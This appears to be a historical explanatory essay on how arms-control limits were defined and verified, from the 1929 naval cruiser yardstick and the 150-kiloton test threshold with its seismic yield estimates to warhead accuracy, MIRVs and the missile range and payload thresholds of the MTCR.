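The yardstick failed as a measurement, but it helped restart talks that had collapsed in 1927. It let the two governments agree that their fleets should be equal before they agreed on what equality meant. In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, Dawes forwarded a letter of 18 July 1929 in which MacDonald accepted equality in cruisers. MacDonald wrote that the countries' different needs "will be resolved by the construction of a yardstick", and that only the yardstick was missing. In April, Hoover had similarly described the idea to reporters as a new basis for discussion when the old one had led nowhere.

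London also received Gibson's speech warmly, but this is weaker evidence for the formula. According to Hansard (1929), the Foreign Secretary called the speech an important statement. The United Press Association's *Mr Gibson's Statement* reports that Stanley Baldwin, then prime minister, made the same declaration on Britain's behalf. Both men were responding to the American offer to reduce every class of warship, and neither is reported as endorsing equivalent tonnage.

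Politics probably did more than the formula to bring the two sides together. MacDonald's party had campaigned for naval limitation to save money, and he conceded equality before he saw any of the formula's weights. The Admiralty's official reason for accepting fifty cruisers was the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty in which governments renounced war.

The two sides had been 200,000 tons apart at Geneva, but after the White House meeting they disagreed mainly about whether three American cruisers should carry 8-inch or 6-inch guns. Stimson decided the remaining differences could wait for a conference and invited MacDonald to the United States.

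## How the 150-kiloton test limit was defined and measured

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that neither side could check directly. The tests took place deep in the rock at closed sites, so a rival had to work out the yield from faint ground motion thousands of kilometres away. This was harder than estimating a cruiser's length from a photograph, as a foreign navy could. The two governments argued about the measurements for most of the next sixteen years.

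### What the treaty limited

The 150-kiloton cap on American and Soviet weapon tests applied only to underground explosions, because a 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The cap did not cover "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for purposes such as developing gas fields and creating underground storage. A second treaty, signed in 1976, limited individual peaceful explosions to the same 150 kilotons and groups of them to a total of 1.5 megatons.

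Because a peaceful nuclear device works the same way as a weapon, the negotiators distinguished the two by location. Timerbaev (2007), who took part in the talks as a Soviet diplomat, explains in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that any explosion at a weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and peaceful explosions could take place only elsewhere. He admits that a country could still pass off a weapons test as a peaceful explosion, but it would gain no extra yield by doing so because the limits were equal.

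Both countries gave up fairly little by agreeing not to test more powerful warheads. By Timerbaev's count, the United States exploded seven devices above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union eighteen, but by then both had essentially finished developing their largest warheads. They also had time for a last round of big tests, because the limit took effect only in March 1976. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, issued in 1974, Kissinger passed on President Nixon's order for a programme to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976.

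### How the negotiators chose 150

The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built the weapons first wanted a sliding quota. As Timerbaev remembers it, this would have allowed one or two tests a year above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea because the quota would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have looked bad.

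The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) proposed banning tests that seismometers measured above magnitude 5.8. The US government then moved to a limit on yield. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* explain that Washington could accept a yield limit if the Soviets supplied enough geological information, which they had agreed to do. The Americans wanted a limit of at least 100 kilotons and had set it "for now at 150".

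Timerbaev tells a livelier story, which he heard ten years later from William Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's. In Hyland's account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, but Kissinger refused and agreed on 200 with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. At the Moscow summit, Nixon asked for 150 instead. Leonid Brezhnev accepted, and when Gromyko kept arguing for 200, Brezhnev told him to sit down and listen. Judging by the minutes, 150 seems to have been less of a last-minute idea, since the Americans already had it in mind while waiting to hear what level Moscow would accept. In both accounts the number looks like a bargaining figure, and in neither is it based on the yield that a particular weapon needed.

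### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and sends out a shock wave. As the shock weakens, it turns into ordinary seismic waves. The fastest are P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path and can travel deep through the Earth to stations on other continents.

To calculate the body-wave magnitude, $m_b$, a seismologist measures the size of the P wave on a station's record, takes its logarithm, and corrects for the distance the wave travelled and the ground under the station. Each additional unit of magnitude corresponds to ten times as much ground motion.

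Seismic stations often record different magnitudes for the same explosion because small geological differences focus or scatter the waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gives a typical standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units before station corrections and 0.1 to 0.15 afterwards. Seismologists reduce the error further by averaging readings from many stations.

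They then convert magnitude to yield with a relation of the form

$$m_b = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. For Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, published values are $a = 4.45$ and $b = 0.75$. Solving for yield gives

$$Y = 10^{(m_b - 4.45)/0.75}$$

so a magnitude of 6.08 means 150 kilotons.

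Because the formula raises ten to a power, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the magnitude is 0.1 too high, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of $10^{0.1/0.75} = 1.36$, and a 150-kiloton test appears to be 204 kilotons.

Analysts can check and improve a yield estimate from P waves by using other kinds of seismic wave. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that at the American test site in Nevada, P waves alone gave the yield to within a factor of 1.45, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between the estimate divided by 1.45 and the estimate multiplied by 1.45. Two methods based on waves that travel through the crust or along the surface were less precise, with factors of 1.74 and 2.13. Combining all three methods still reduced the factor to 1.33, because their errors were largely independent.

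### The difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan

American seismologists knew the yields of American tests, so they first fitted their formula to explosions in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a P wave. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and absorbs little, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal at distant stations than one of equal yield in Nevada.

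The table compares the Semipalatinsk formula with a published one for Nevada, $m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y$.

| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |
| Yield at magnitude 5.8 | 209 kilotons | 63 kilotons |
| Effect on yield of reading the magnitude 0.1 too high | 33% too high | 36% too high |

A 150-kiloton explosion produces a seismic magnitude 0.4 units higher at the Soviet test site than at the Nevada site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would therefore estimate its yield at 467 kilotons, more than three times the true figure.

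The second row shows the effect of the magnitude limit the Pentagon proposed. A limit of magnitude 5.8 would have been much easier to check than a yield limit because it didn't require knowing the geology. But it would have let the United States test weapons more than three times as powerful as those the Soviet Union could test. The negotiators chose a yield limit, which was equal for both sides but depended on a correction they had not yet agreed on.

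The evidence for the correction was indirect but came from many kinds of measurement, including heat flow from the ground and the speed of seismic waves under the western United States. One of the clearest signs came from comparing P waves with surface waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and mostly avoid the hot rock. For the same strength of surface wave, Soviet tests produced P waves 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units larger than Nevada tests. Panels of seismologists advising the American government repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

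Geology can affect yield estimates even within a single test site. Ringdal (1989) compared explosions in the southwest and northeast of the Shagan River area, part of the Semipalatinsk site, and found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units. An error that size changes the estimated yield by about half. A later analysis found a difference of only 0.07.

### The charges of Soviet cheating

The 1974 negotiators foresaw part of this problem, so a protocol to the treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and report the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct area. The other side could then use the data to calibrate its formula. The two countries were to exchange this information when they ratified the treaty. The US Senate did not ratify it, partly because senators doubted that Soviet yields could be measured well enough, so the Americans did not get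 the data that would have improved the measurements.

The data might not have satisfied the doubters anyway, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. A government that understated the yields of its calibration explosions would make all its later tests look smaller too.

Both countries said they would observe the limit while the treaty was unratified. According to a list Timerbaev kept, by 1985 the Americans had sent the Soviets 13 queries about tests that seemed too large, and the Soviets had sent 8 in return. These exchanges were quiet, but the Reagan administration made its suspicions public and told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

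Part of the case rested on the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests, which were well above those of 150-kiloton tests in Nevada. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the charges on a failure to allow properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion and reproduced calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. With a site correction of 0.35, the P waves gave an average of 153 kilotons, and adding surface waves where available lowered it to 150. Without the correction, the average would have been over 400. Sykes's group chose 0.35 because it made the P waves agree with the surface waves, so the result was not simply tuned to fit the treaty.

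The administration's supporters also pointed out that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk had become much larger about two years after the treaty was signed. This showed that the Soviets were exceeding the limit only if they had already been testing right up to it, and nobody knew whether they had. They might also have moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site. The Office of Technology Assessment added that a government that had cheated was unlikely to invite the Americans to calibrate its test site, because a better formula could expose past violations as well as future ones.

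A few estimates above 150 kilotons were weak evidence of a violation. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates over the limit, depending on the correction used, and the same method gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. Officials at the time usually said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. With errors of that size, a country that tested twenty devices at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 percent chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared judging compliance to running a speed trap, where police allow for errors in the radar and the speedometer. By that standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to indicate a probable violation.

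A country could not rely on that margin to hide tests above the limit. An administration official told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would produce an estimate of 150 kilotons or less was under one in forty, and the chance that two such tests would both do so was about one in 1,600. A country planning to cheat also could not know in advance whether the estimate would be too low or too high, and its 300-kiloton test might be estimated at 450.

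The calculation assumes that each test's error is independent, but an error in the site correction would bias every yield estimate in the same direction. A country that knew its rivals were underestimating its yields could exploit this for years. Calibrating the test site was therefore more useful than making each reading a little more precise.

### Measuring beside the explosion

The administration wanted to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the device. When the device explodes, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at a point that moves up the hole. Instruments at the surface record how fast the intact cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock. A larger explosion drives a faster shock, so engineers can calculate the yield from this speed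 and a model of the surrounding rock.

CORRTEX's claimed accuracy for tests above 50 kilotons was a factor of 1.3, and the administration came to require this accuracy for verification. In 1974 a factor of two had been acceptable. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that many people thought the standard had changed only because a new instrument could meet it. It also calculated that seismic methods would be equally accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated. CORRTEX needed foreign technicians at the site for every test and could not detect secret tests elsewhere, so the agency suggested using it for a few calibration shots and relying on seismometers after that.

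In 1988 the two governments tried out the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) reports a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion on 14 September, calculated with formulas that predated the experiment. Another seismic analysis gave 112 kilotons.

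Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in a 2005 newspaper interview that the American shot had reached 180 kilotons, although the two sides had agreed to stay within 150. Timerbaev repeats the claim and adds that the embarrassed Americans asked the Soviets not to discuss it publicly. Both accounts are Soviet recollections from years later. If they are right, the United States, which had accused the Soviet Union of oversized tests, exceeded the limit by a fifth in front of Soviet observers, probably by accident.

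New protocols in June 1990 gave inspectors much of the access the Americans had wanted. They could visit a site during preparations, take rock samples, examine the container that held the device, and measure the shock wave underground. The treaty came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so there were very few tests left to measure.

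Soviet scientists also began to publish yields of past tests in 1989. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* fitted a formula to explosions around the world and found that adding the new Soviet figures hardly changed it. Ringdal compared four of the published yields with seismic records from Norway and found that estimates based on crustal waves fitted them much better than ordinary P-wave magnitudes did. These results support the seismologists' side of the argument but don't quite settle it, because the yields were Soviet declarations that nobody had measured independently at the time of the tests.

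Researchers are still improving the conversion from seismic magnitude to yield. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a separate formula from peaceful explosions, which the Soviets carried out away from the weapons test sites.

### Explosions too small to measure

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size. This rule is simpler than a 150-kiloton limit but harder to check. Nobody could hide a 150-kiloton explosion, and the only dispute was about how large it was. It is much harder to tell whether a very small nuclear explosion happened at all.

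Small earthquakes and mining blasts produce seismic signals similar to those of small nuclear tests and are far more common. A country can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this can make the signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies, though probably only 7 to 10 times smaller at high frequencies. The agency thought decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that the technology of 1988 could reliably identify a muffled test.

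The dispute over such tests sharpened in October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. American compliance reports had suggested since 2019 that China and Russia were probably testing in secret. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno alleged that China had carried out a decoupled nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others of less than a kiloton, according to Piotrowski (2026), *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Another American official later gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal.

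China denied the charge. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), its ambassador in Vienna cited a statement by the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, that it had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test. But this was weak evidence of China's innocence. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) explained that its stations had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. It could not tell what had caused them, because both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest nuclear explosion the network can identify.

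The Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion, which means about thirty times as much ground motion as an event of magnitude 2.75. Seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions at a different site, so its estimates for explosions this small are very uncertain. If the formula does hold, a magnitude of 2.75 could mean 5 tonnes of TNT in solid rock, about 120 tonnes in a cavity that made the signal ten times smaller, or 1,600 tonnes in one that made it seventy times smaller. It could also mean a small earthquake.

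*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an assessment by the German foreign policy institute SWP, considers the seismic evidence inconclusive but China's explanations unconvincing. It advises Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously. As in the 1980s, missing ratifications block measures that could help resolve the dispute. The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but members can use them only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

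## Why explosive yield stopped tracking the power to destroy targets

By 1990 each superpower could measure the yield of the other's nuclear tests fairly well, but yield had become a poor guide to what a missile force could destroy. What a force can destroy also depends on how many warheads its missiles carry, how close the warheads land to their targets and how strong the targets are. Since the early 1960s engineers had made missiles far more accurate and had learned to put as many as ten warheads on a single missile.

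### Blast radius and equivalent megatons

A nuclear explosion destroys most buildings by blast, a wave of compressed air. The pressure at a given distance depends roughly on how much energy the explosion releases for each cubic metre of air within that distance. A sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume, so it takes eight times the yield to produce the same pressure twice as far away. The radius of destruction $R$ therefore grows with the cube root of the yield $Y$, and the area $A$ grows with the square of the radius:

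$$R \propto Y^{1/3} \qquad A \propto Y^{2/3}$$

A warhead with eight times the yield destroys only four times the area. Much of the extra energy hits places near the explosion that the smaller warhead would have flattened anyway.

Analysts allow for this by counting "equivalent megatons", which Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* defines as the yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds. A one-megaton warhead counts as 1, while a 100-kiloton warhead counts as $0.1^{2/3}$, or about 0.215, so ten of them count as 2.15. The ten smaller warheads release the same total energy as the one-megaton warhead but can destroy more than twice the area, provided the areas they destroy do not overlap. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) still uses equivalent megatons to compare arsenals.

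The correction can reverse a ranking. The table gives 1977 figures for three American missiles, taken from the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978).

| Missile | Warheads | Megatons | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II (land-based) | 54 | 486 | 232 |
| Minuteman III (land-based) | 1,650 | 280.5 | 512 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 4,960 | 198 | 595 |

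Titan II had the most megatons of the three and the fewest equivalent megatons.

### Accuracy and the chance of destroying a silo

Equivalent megatons are a good measure of destructive power against large, spread-out targets such as cities. A missile silo is a small underground shaft that can survive very high pressure, so a warhead has to explode very close to it to destroy it, and accuracy matters more than yield.

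The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If $R$ is the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion destroys the target, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/\text{CEP})^2}$$

*Notes on Firing Theory* gives this version of the formula. When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the target. The chance rises to 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP and falls to 16 percent when it is half the CEP. The formula assumes that the warhead works, that misses are equally likely in every direction, and that the target is destroyed if and only if it is within the lethal radius.

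Since the lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield, the exponent is proportional to

$$K = \frac{Y^{2/3}}{\text{CEP}^2}$$

Halving the CEP multiplies $K$ by four. To get the same increase from yield, a designer would need a warhead eight times as powerful.

According to the Congressional Budget Office, a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet has less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. Reducing the CEP to 600 feet raises the chance to almost 90 percent. A 20-kiloton warhead with the same 600-foot CEP has less than a 20 percent chance, so yield still mattered at that accuracy. The calculations below use a lethal radius of about 1,100 feet for one megaton, which fits all three of the office's figures.

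### Titan II and Minuteman III compared

Titan II carried the most powerful warhead the United States ever put on a missile. The W78, the warhead for the improved Minuteman III, had a yield of 335 to 350 kilotons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001). The CEPs in the table come from the Congressional Budget Office. Its CEP for the W78 was a forecast, but *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2013) later listed 100 to 200 metres (roughly 330 to 660 feet) for Minuteman III.

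| | Titan II | Minuteman III with W78 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per warhead | 9 megatons | 0.335 megatons |
| CEP | 3,000 feet | 600 feet |
| Lethal radius against the silo | About 2,290 feet | About 760 feet |
| $K$, with CEP in thousands of feet | 0.48 | 1.34 |
| Chance of destroying the silo | 33% | 67% |
| Warheads per missile | 1 | 3 |

The Titan warhead had 27 times the yield of the W78 but was only half as likely to destroy a silo. Three W78s aimed at three silos would destroy two of them on average. A warhead with Titan's accuracy would need 125 times the W78's yield, or about 42 megatons, to match it.

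These percentages are less exact than they look. The Congressional Budget Office warned that nobody could know a missile's true accuracy in war. The United States fired its test missiles across the Pacific to Kwajalein, and small variations in the Earth's gravity along that route differ from those on the Arctic route to the Soviet Union. Tests were also expensive, so there were few of them. Because treaties banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, nobody could test how much a silo would withstand.

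### Fewer megatons and more accurate warheads

The total yield of the American stockpile peaked at about 20,000 megatons in 1960, by the usual figures, and fell steeply as the Air Force retired its largest bombs. In 1977 the country's long-range missiles and bombers carried about 3,180 megatons. The 1977 figure omits shorter-range weapons, but they could account for only a small part of the difference.

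The decline continued after 1977. The ballistic missiles in that year's total carried about 1,510 megatons. The warhead numbers and yields for 2017 in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) add up to about 345 megatons, 77 percent less.

Over the same forty years, the threat to silos increased. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office thought the existing Minuteman force could destroy no more than 40 to 60 percent of Soviet land-based missiles, even if it struck first. Kristensen and his co-authors estimated that the United States could now destroy all of Russia's silo-based missiles with about a fifth of its deployed ballistic missile warheads.

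Part of that change came from Russia having fewer silos. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 in the late 1970s, while Russia had 136 missiles in silos in 2017. Sending two warheads to each of 1,400 silos would take 2,800, more than twice as many as American missiles carried in 2017. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026), a reissued 1985 study, makes the general point that the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces depends on both sides. It changes with the number and hardness of the targets, and with whether the enemy launches its missiles before the warheads arrive.

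But individual warheads had also become far more likely to destroy a hardened silo. A Poseidon warhead of 1977, with a yield of 40 kilotons and a CEP of 1,500 feet (about 460 metres), had about a 4 percent chance of destroying the silo hardened to 2,000 pounds per square inch. For the 100-kiloton W76 warhead on the later Trident II submarine missile, with a CEP of about 100 metres, the formula gives 81 percent.

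### A new fuze for an old warhead

In 2009 the US Navy began receiving W76 warheads with a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes. Kristensen and colleagues calculated that the new fuze greatly increased the chance of destroying a silo, although the warhead's yield and the missile's accuracy had not changed.

A 100-kiloton explosion can destroy a silo from anywhere inside a dome-shaped space above and around it. The older fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead that was going to overshoot slightly could pass through the dome without exploding. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. A warhead that is higher than planned will overshoot, so the fuze uses the measurement to set a detonation height that falls inside the dome. Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo so that more warheads pass over it.

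The US military assumes that the strongest Russian silos can withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch. The lethal radius on the ground against these silos is about the same as the CEP, so the old fuze gave roughly an even chance of destroying one. Kristensen and colleagues put the chance with the new fuze at 86 percent. For a target that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, the new fuze raises the chance from 83 to 99 percent. The Navy would have needed a warhead of nearly 500 kilotons to raise an even chance to 86 percent through yield alone.

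The article says the fuze tripled the killing power of the force. In 2021 the Center for Public Integrity reported a lower estimate from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who thought the fuzes had roughly doubled the submarine fleet's destructive power. The two estimates may measure different things. A planner who wants 86 percent confidence of destroying a particular silo needs one new warhead instead of three old ones. But if each warhead goes to a different silo, the number destroyed rises by a factor of only about 1.7.

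*Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (Physics Today, 2017) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that makes American warheads, denied that the warhead had gained any new military capability. Britain, which uses the same fuzing system, said its warhead's destructive power was unchanged, which is true of the yield. The American denial is harder to defend, because the Pentagon wrote in its budget documents for 2016 that the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997 George Nanos, then the admiral in charge of the Navy's missile programme, had also written that a new fuze and the more accurate Trident II would let the W76 attack hardened targets.

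Other experts accepted that the fuze made the warheads more effective but disagreed about the consequences. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Center for Public Integrity that Russia or China might use nuclear weapons early in a crisis if they expected to lose them. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, thought it was hard to know whether the improvement would have that effect. Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama White House, said better accuracy had helped persuade military leaders that the United States could manage with about a third fewer deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues concede that Russian planners already expected to lose their silos to American land-based missiles.

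The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted a W76 as one warhead whichever fuze it had. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, called stockpile size "a crude measure" of a country's strategic capabilities. He was arguing that China's smaller arsenal was more dangerous than its size suggested, but the argument also applies to US forces.

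### Larger warheads under the test limit

The 150-kiloton limit applied only to tests, so both countries could still build and deploy more powerful warheads. The American W78, for example, was not yet in service in January 1978, nearly two years after the limit took effect. It later replaced some Minuteman warheads that had about half its yield.

The Soviet Union did the same with larger warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archive documents to list the country's missiles and their yields. The version of the SS-18 that entered service in 1979 carried ten warheads of 500 kilotons each, and its 1988 successor carried ten of 800 kilotons.

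Designers could use warheads they had already tested, or test a new design at reduced yield. A thermonuclear warhead has a small first stage that sets off a more powerful second one, so engineers can explode the first stage with a weakened second stage and calculate what the complete weapon would do. The calculation is less certain than a full test, and the limit probably made it harder to develop very large warheads of an entirely new type.

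Even a ban on deploying warheads above 150 kilotons would not have protected silos for long. With Trident II's accuracy, a 150-kiloton warhead has about an 89 percent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 2,000 pounds per square inch, compared with 33 percent for Titan II.

### Multiple warheads and the SALT agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced agreements in 1972 and 1979. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers, which for land-based missiles meant mainly silos. Satellites could photograph silos, so each side could count the other's without sending inspectors.

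When each missile carried one warhead, a launcher count was also a useful guide to the danger of a surprise attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying an enemy silo. An attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 700 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has about 300. The Congressional Budget Office called such an attack "self-disarming".

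Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, changed this arithmetic. If each missile carries ten warheads, each with the same 70 percent chance of destroying a silo, the attacker can send two warheads to every silo with 200 missiles. The attack destroys about 910 of the victim's missiles and leaves the attacker with 800. In practice it would be less reliable, because the first explosion at a silo could destroy the second warhead as it arrived.

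The 1972 agreement did not restrict MIRVs. According to Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,254 land-based missiles of the main types in 1970, each with one warhead. By 1985 it had only 11 percent more launchers (1,397), but they carried about 6,100 separately targetable warheads, almost five times as many as in 1970. The launcher limit left so much room for growth that some American intelligence analysts had projected 14,000 warheads.

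Launcher counts were also a misleading measure of who was ahead. In a SALT II-era paper that the Nautilus Institute posted in 2012, P. J. Friel credited the Soviet Union with over 2,500 missiles and bombers and the United States with over 2,000. But the American force could deliver over 10,000 warheads, and the Soviet force only a little over half as many.

Some Americans preferred to compare throw-weight, the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the stage that releases them. Friel gives the main Soviet missiles a throw-weight of either 7,000 pounds or 15,000 to 20,000 pounds, depending on the missile, which was three and a half to ten times that of Minuteman. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or larger warheads, a potential that launcher counts missed. Podvig reports that around 1976 American intelligence agencies began using measures based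 on the throw-weight each side would have left after a first attack, and these measures made the Soviet Union look dangerously strong.

But throw-weight does not measure accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office calculated what would happen if 264 SS-18s, with eight warheads each, attacked all 1,054 American missile silos. With a CEP of 1,500 feet, they would destroy about 40 percent of the missiles, and with 1,200 feet, about 55 percent. A future missile with similar payload and yield, but a CEP of 600 feet and slightly better reliability, would destroy over 90 percent. The attacker could not count on that result, because between 5 and 25 percent of the missiles might survive.

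American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. It credited the improved missiles of the late 1970s with CEPs of 220 to 280 metres, and in 1981 it reported that two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. Soviet documents found by Podvig put the actual CEP at 350 to 400 metres. For two of the SS-18's 500-kiloton warheads, the kill formula gives a 79 percent chance of destroying a silo with a CEP of 250 metres, but only 51 percent with 370 metres, before allowing for missile failures. Podvig concludes that the Soviet force barely reached the capability reported in 1981 by 1991. By then the United States had built the accurate MX and Trident II missiles, partly in response to the reported threat.

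The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missiles with MIRVs, but the ceiling was high. The Congressional Budget Office also mentioned the possibility of a strict limit on missile flight tests. Such a limit could have slowed improvements in accuracy without requiring anyone to measure a CEP, because engineers need test flights to refine a guidance system and to trust it.

### Where yield still matters

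Yield matters most against cities, which are so large that a miss of a few hundred metres makes little difference. Equivalent megatons are a better measure for cities than plain megatons, though a warhead exploding over farmland still adds as much to the total as one exploding over a city centre. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports lower estimates of deaths from a large nuclear exchange for the Soviet Union than for the United States. It attributes the difference mainly to the different yields of the weapons landing in each country, and partly to the larger share of the Soviet population living in the countryside.

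For radioactive fallout, plain megatons can be a better guide than equivalent megatons, because the amount of radioactive material rises in direct proportion to the yield that comes from splitting atoms, not to its two-thirds power. Fallout also depends on the height of the explosion, since one on or near the ground sucks up soil, which becomes radioactive and falls back to earth over a wide area. Before the new fuze, attacks on silos relied heavily on ground explosions, and the Congressional Budget Office expected that even a war limited to attacks on nuclear forces would kill millions of people.

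Yield also still matters for destroying command posts deep underground. Kristensen and colleagues describe a possible Russian structure with rooms 800 feet down, and expect the United States to reserve its most powerful warheads for such targets. However accurate the missile, a warhead that explodes at the surface is at least 800 feet from those rooms. If the shock in rock follows roughly the same cube-root rule, destroying a shelter twice as deep takes a warhead eight times as powerful. The alternative is to blast craters over every entrance and trap the people inside, but that requires knowing where all the entrances are.

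## How missile range and payload limits are defined and tested

Accuracy mattered most to the two superpowers, because each already had thousands of warheads that could reach the other. Many other countries had no missile that could carry a nuclear warhead even to a neighbour's capital. To stop them from acquiring one, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) asks its members to restrict exports of missiles above a certain range and payload. A missile's range and payload are harder to specify than a ship's weight, because the missile flies farther with a lighter load.

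### The MTCR line

*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is a first-hand account of the regime's negotiation by a Pentagon official who took part. Seven governments negotiated the regime from 1982 to 1987, when they announced it. They had reached an interim agreement in 1985. The threshold they set covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

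*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Speier's reasons for the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre limits. Five hundred kilograms was "the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon". Three hundred kilometres was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely. But Seoul and Pyongyang are only about 200 kilometres apart, so a missile with a range well under 300 kilometres could carry a warhead from one to the other.

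The 500-kilogram weight limit was based on the assumption that a new nuclear state could not build a lighter warhead. Historical figures in *Nuclear Missile Delivery Capabilities in Emerging Nuclear States* (Li, 1997) mostly support this. The first American and French missile warheads weighed 1,400 and 1,500 kilograms, South Africa's bombs weighed about 900, and an unbuilt Swedish design would have weighed 600. But experienced designers could make much lighter weapons, and one American nuclear artillery shell weighed under 135 kilograms. Li expected newcomers to make lighter warheads than the first nuclear powers had, because published information showed them what was possible. The limit was therefore partly a guess about how quickly their engineers would learn.

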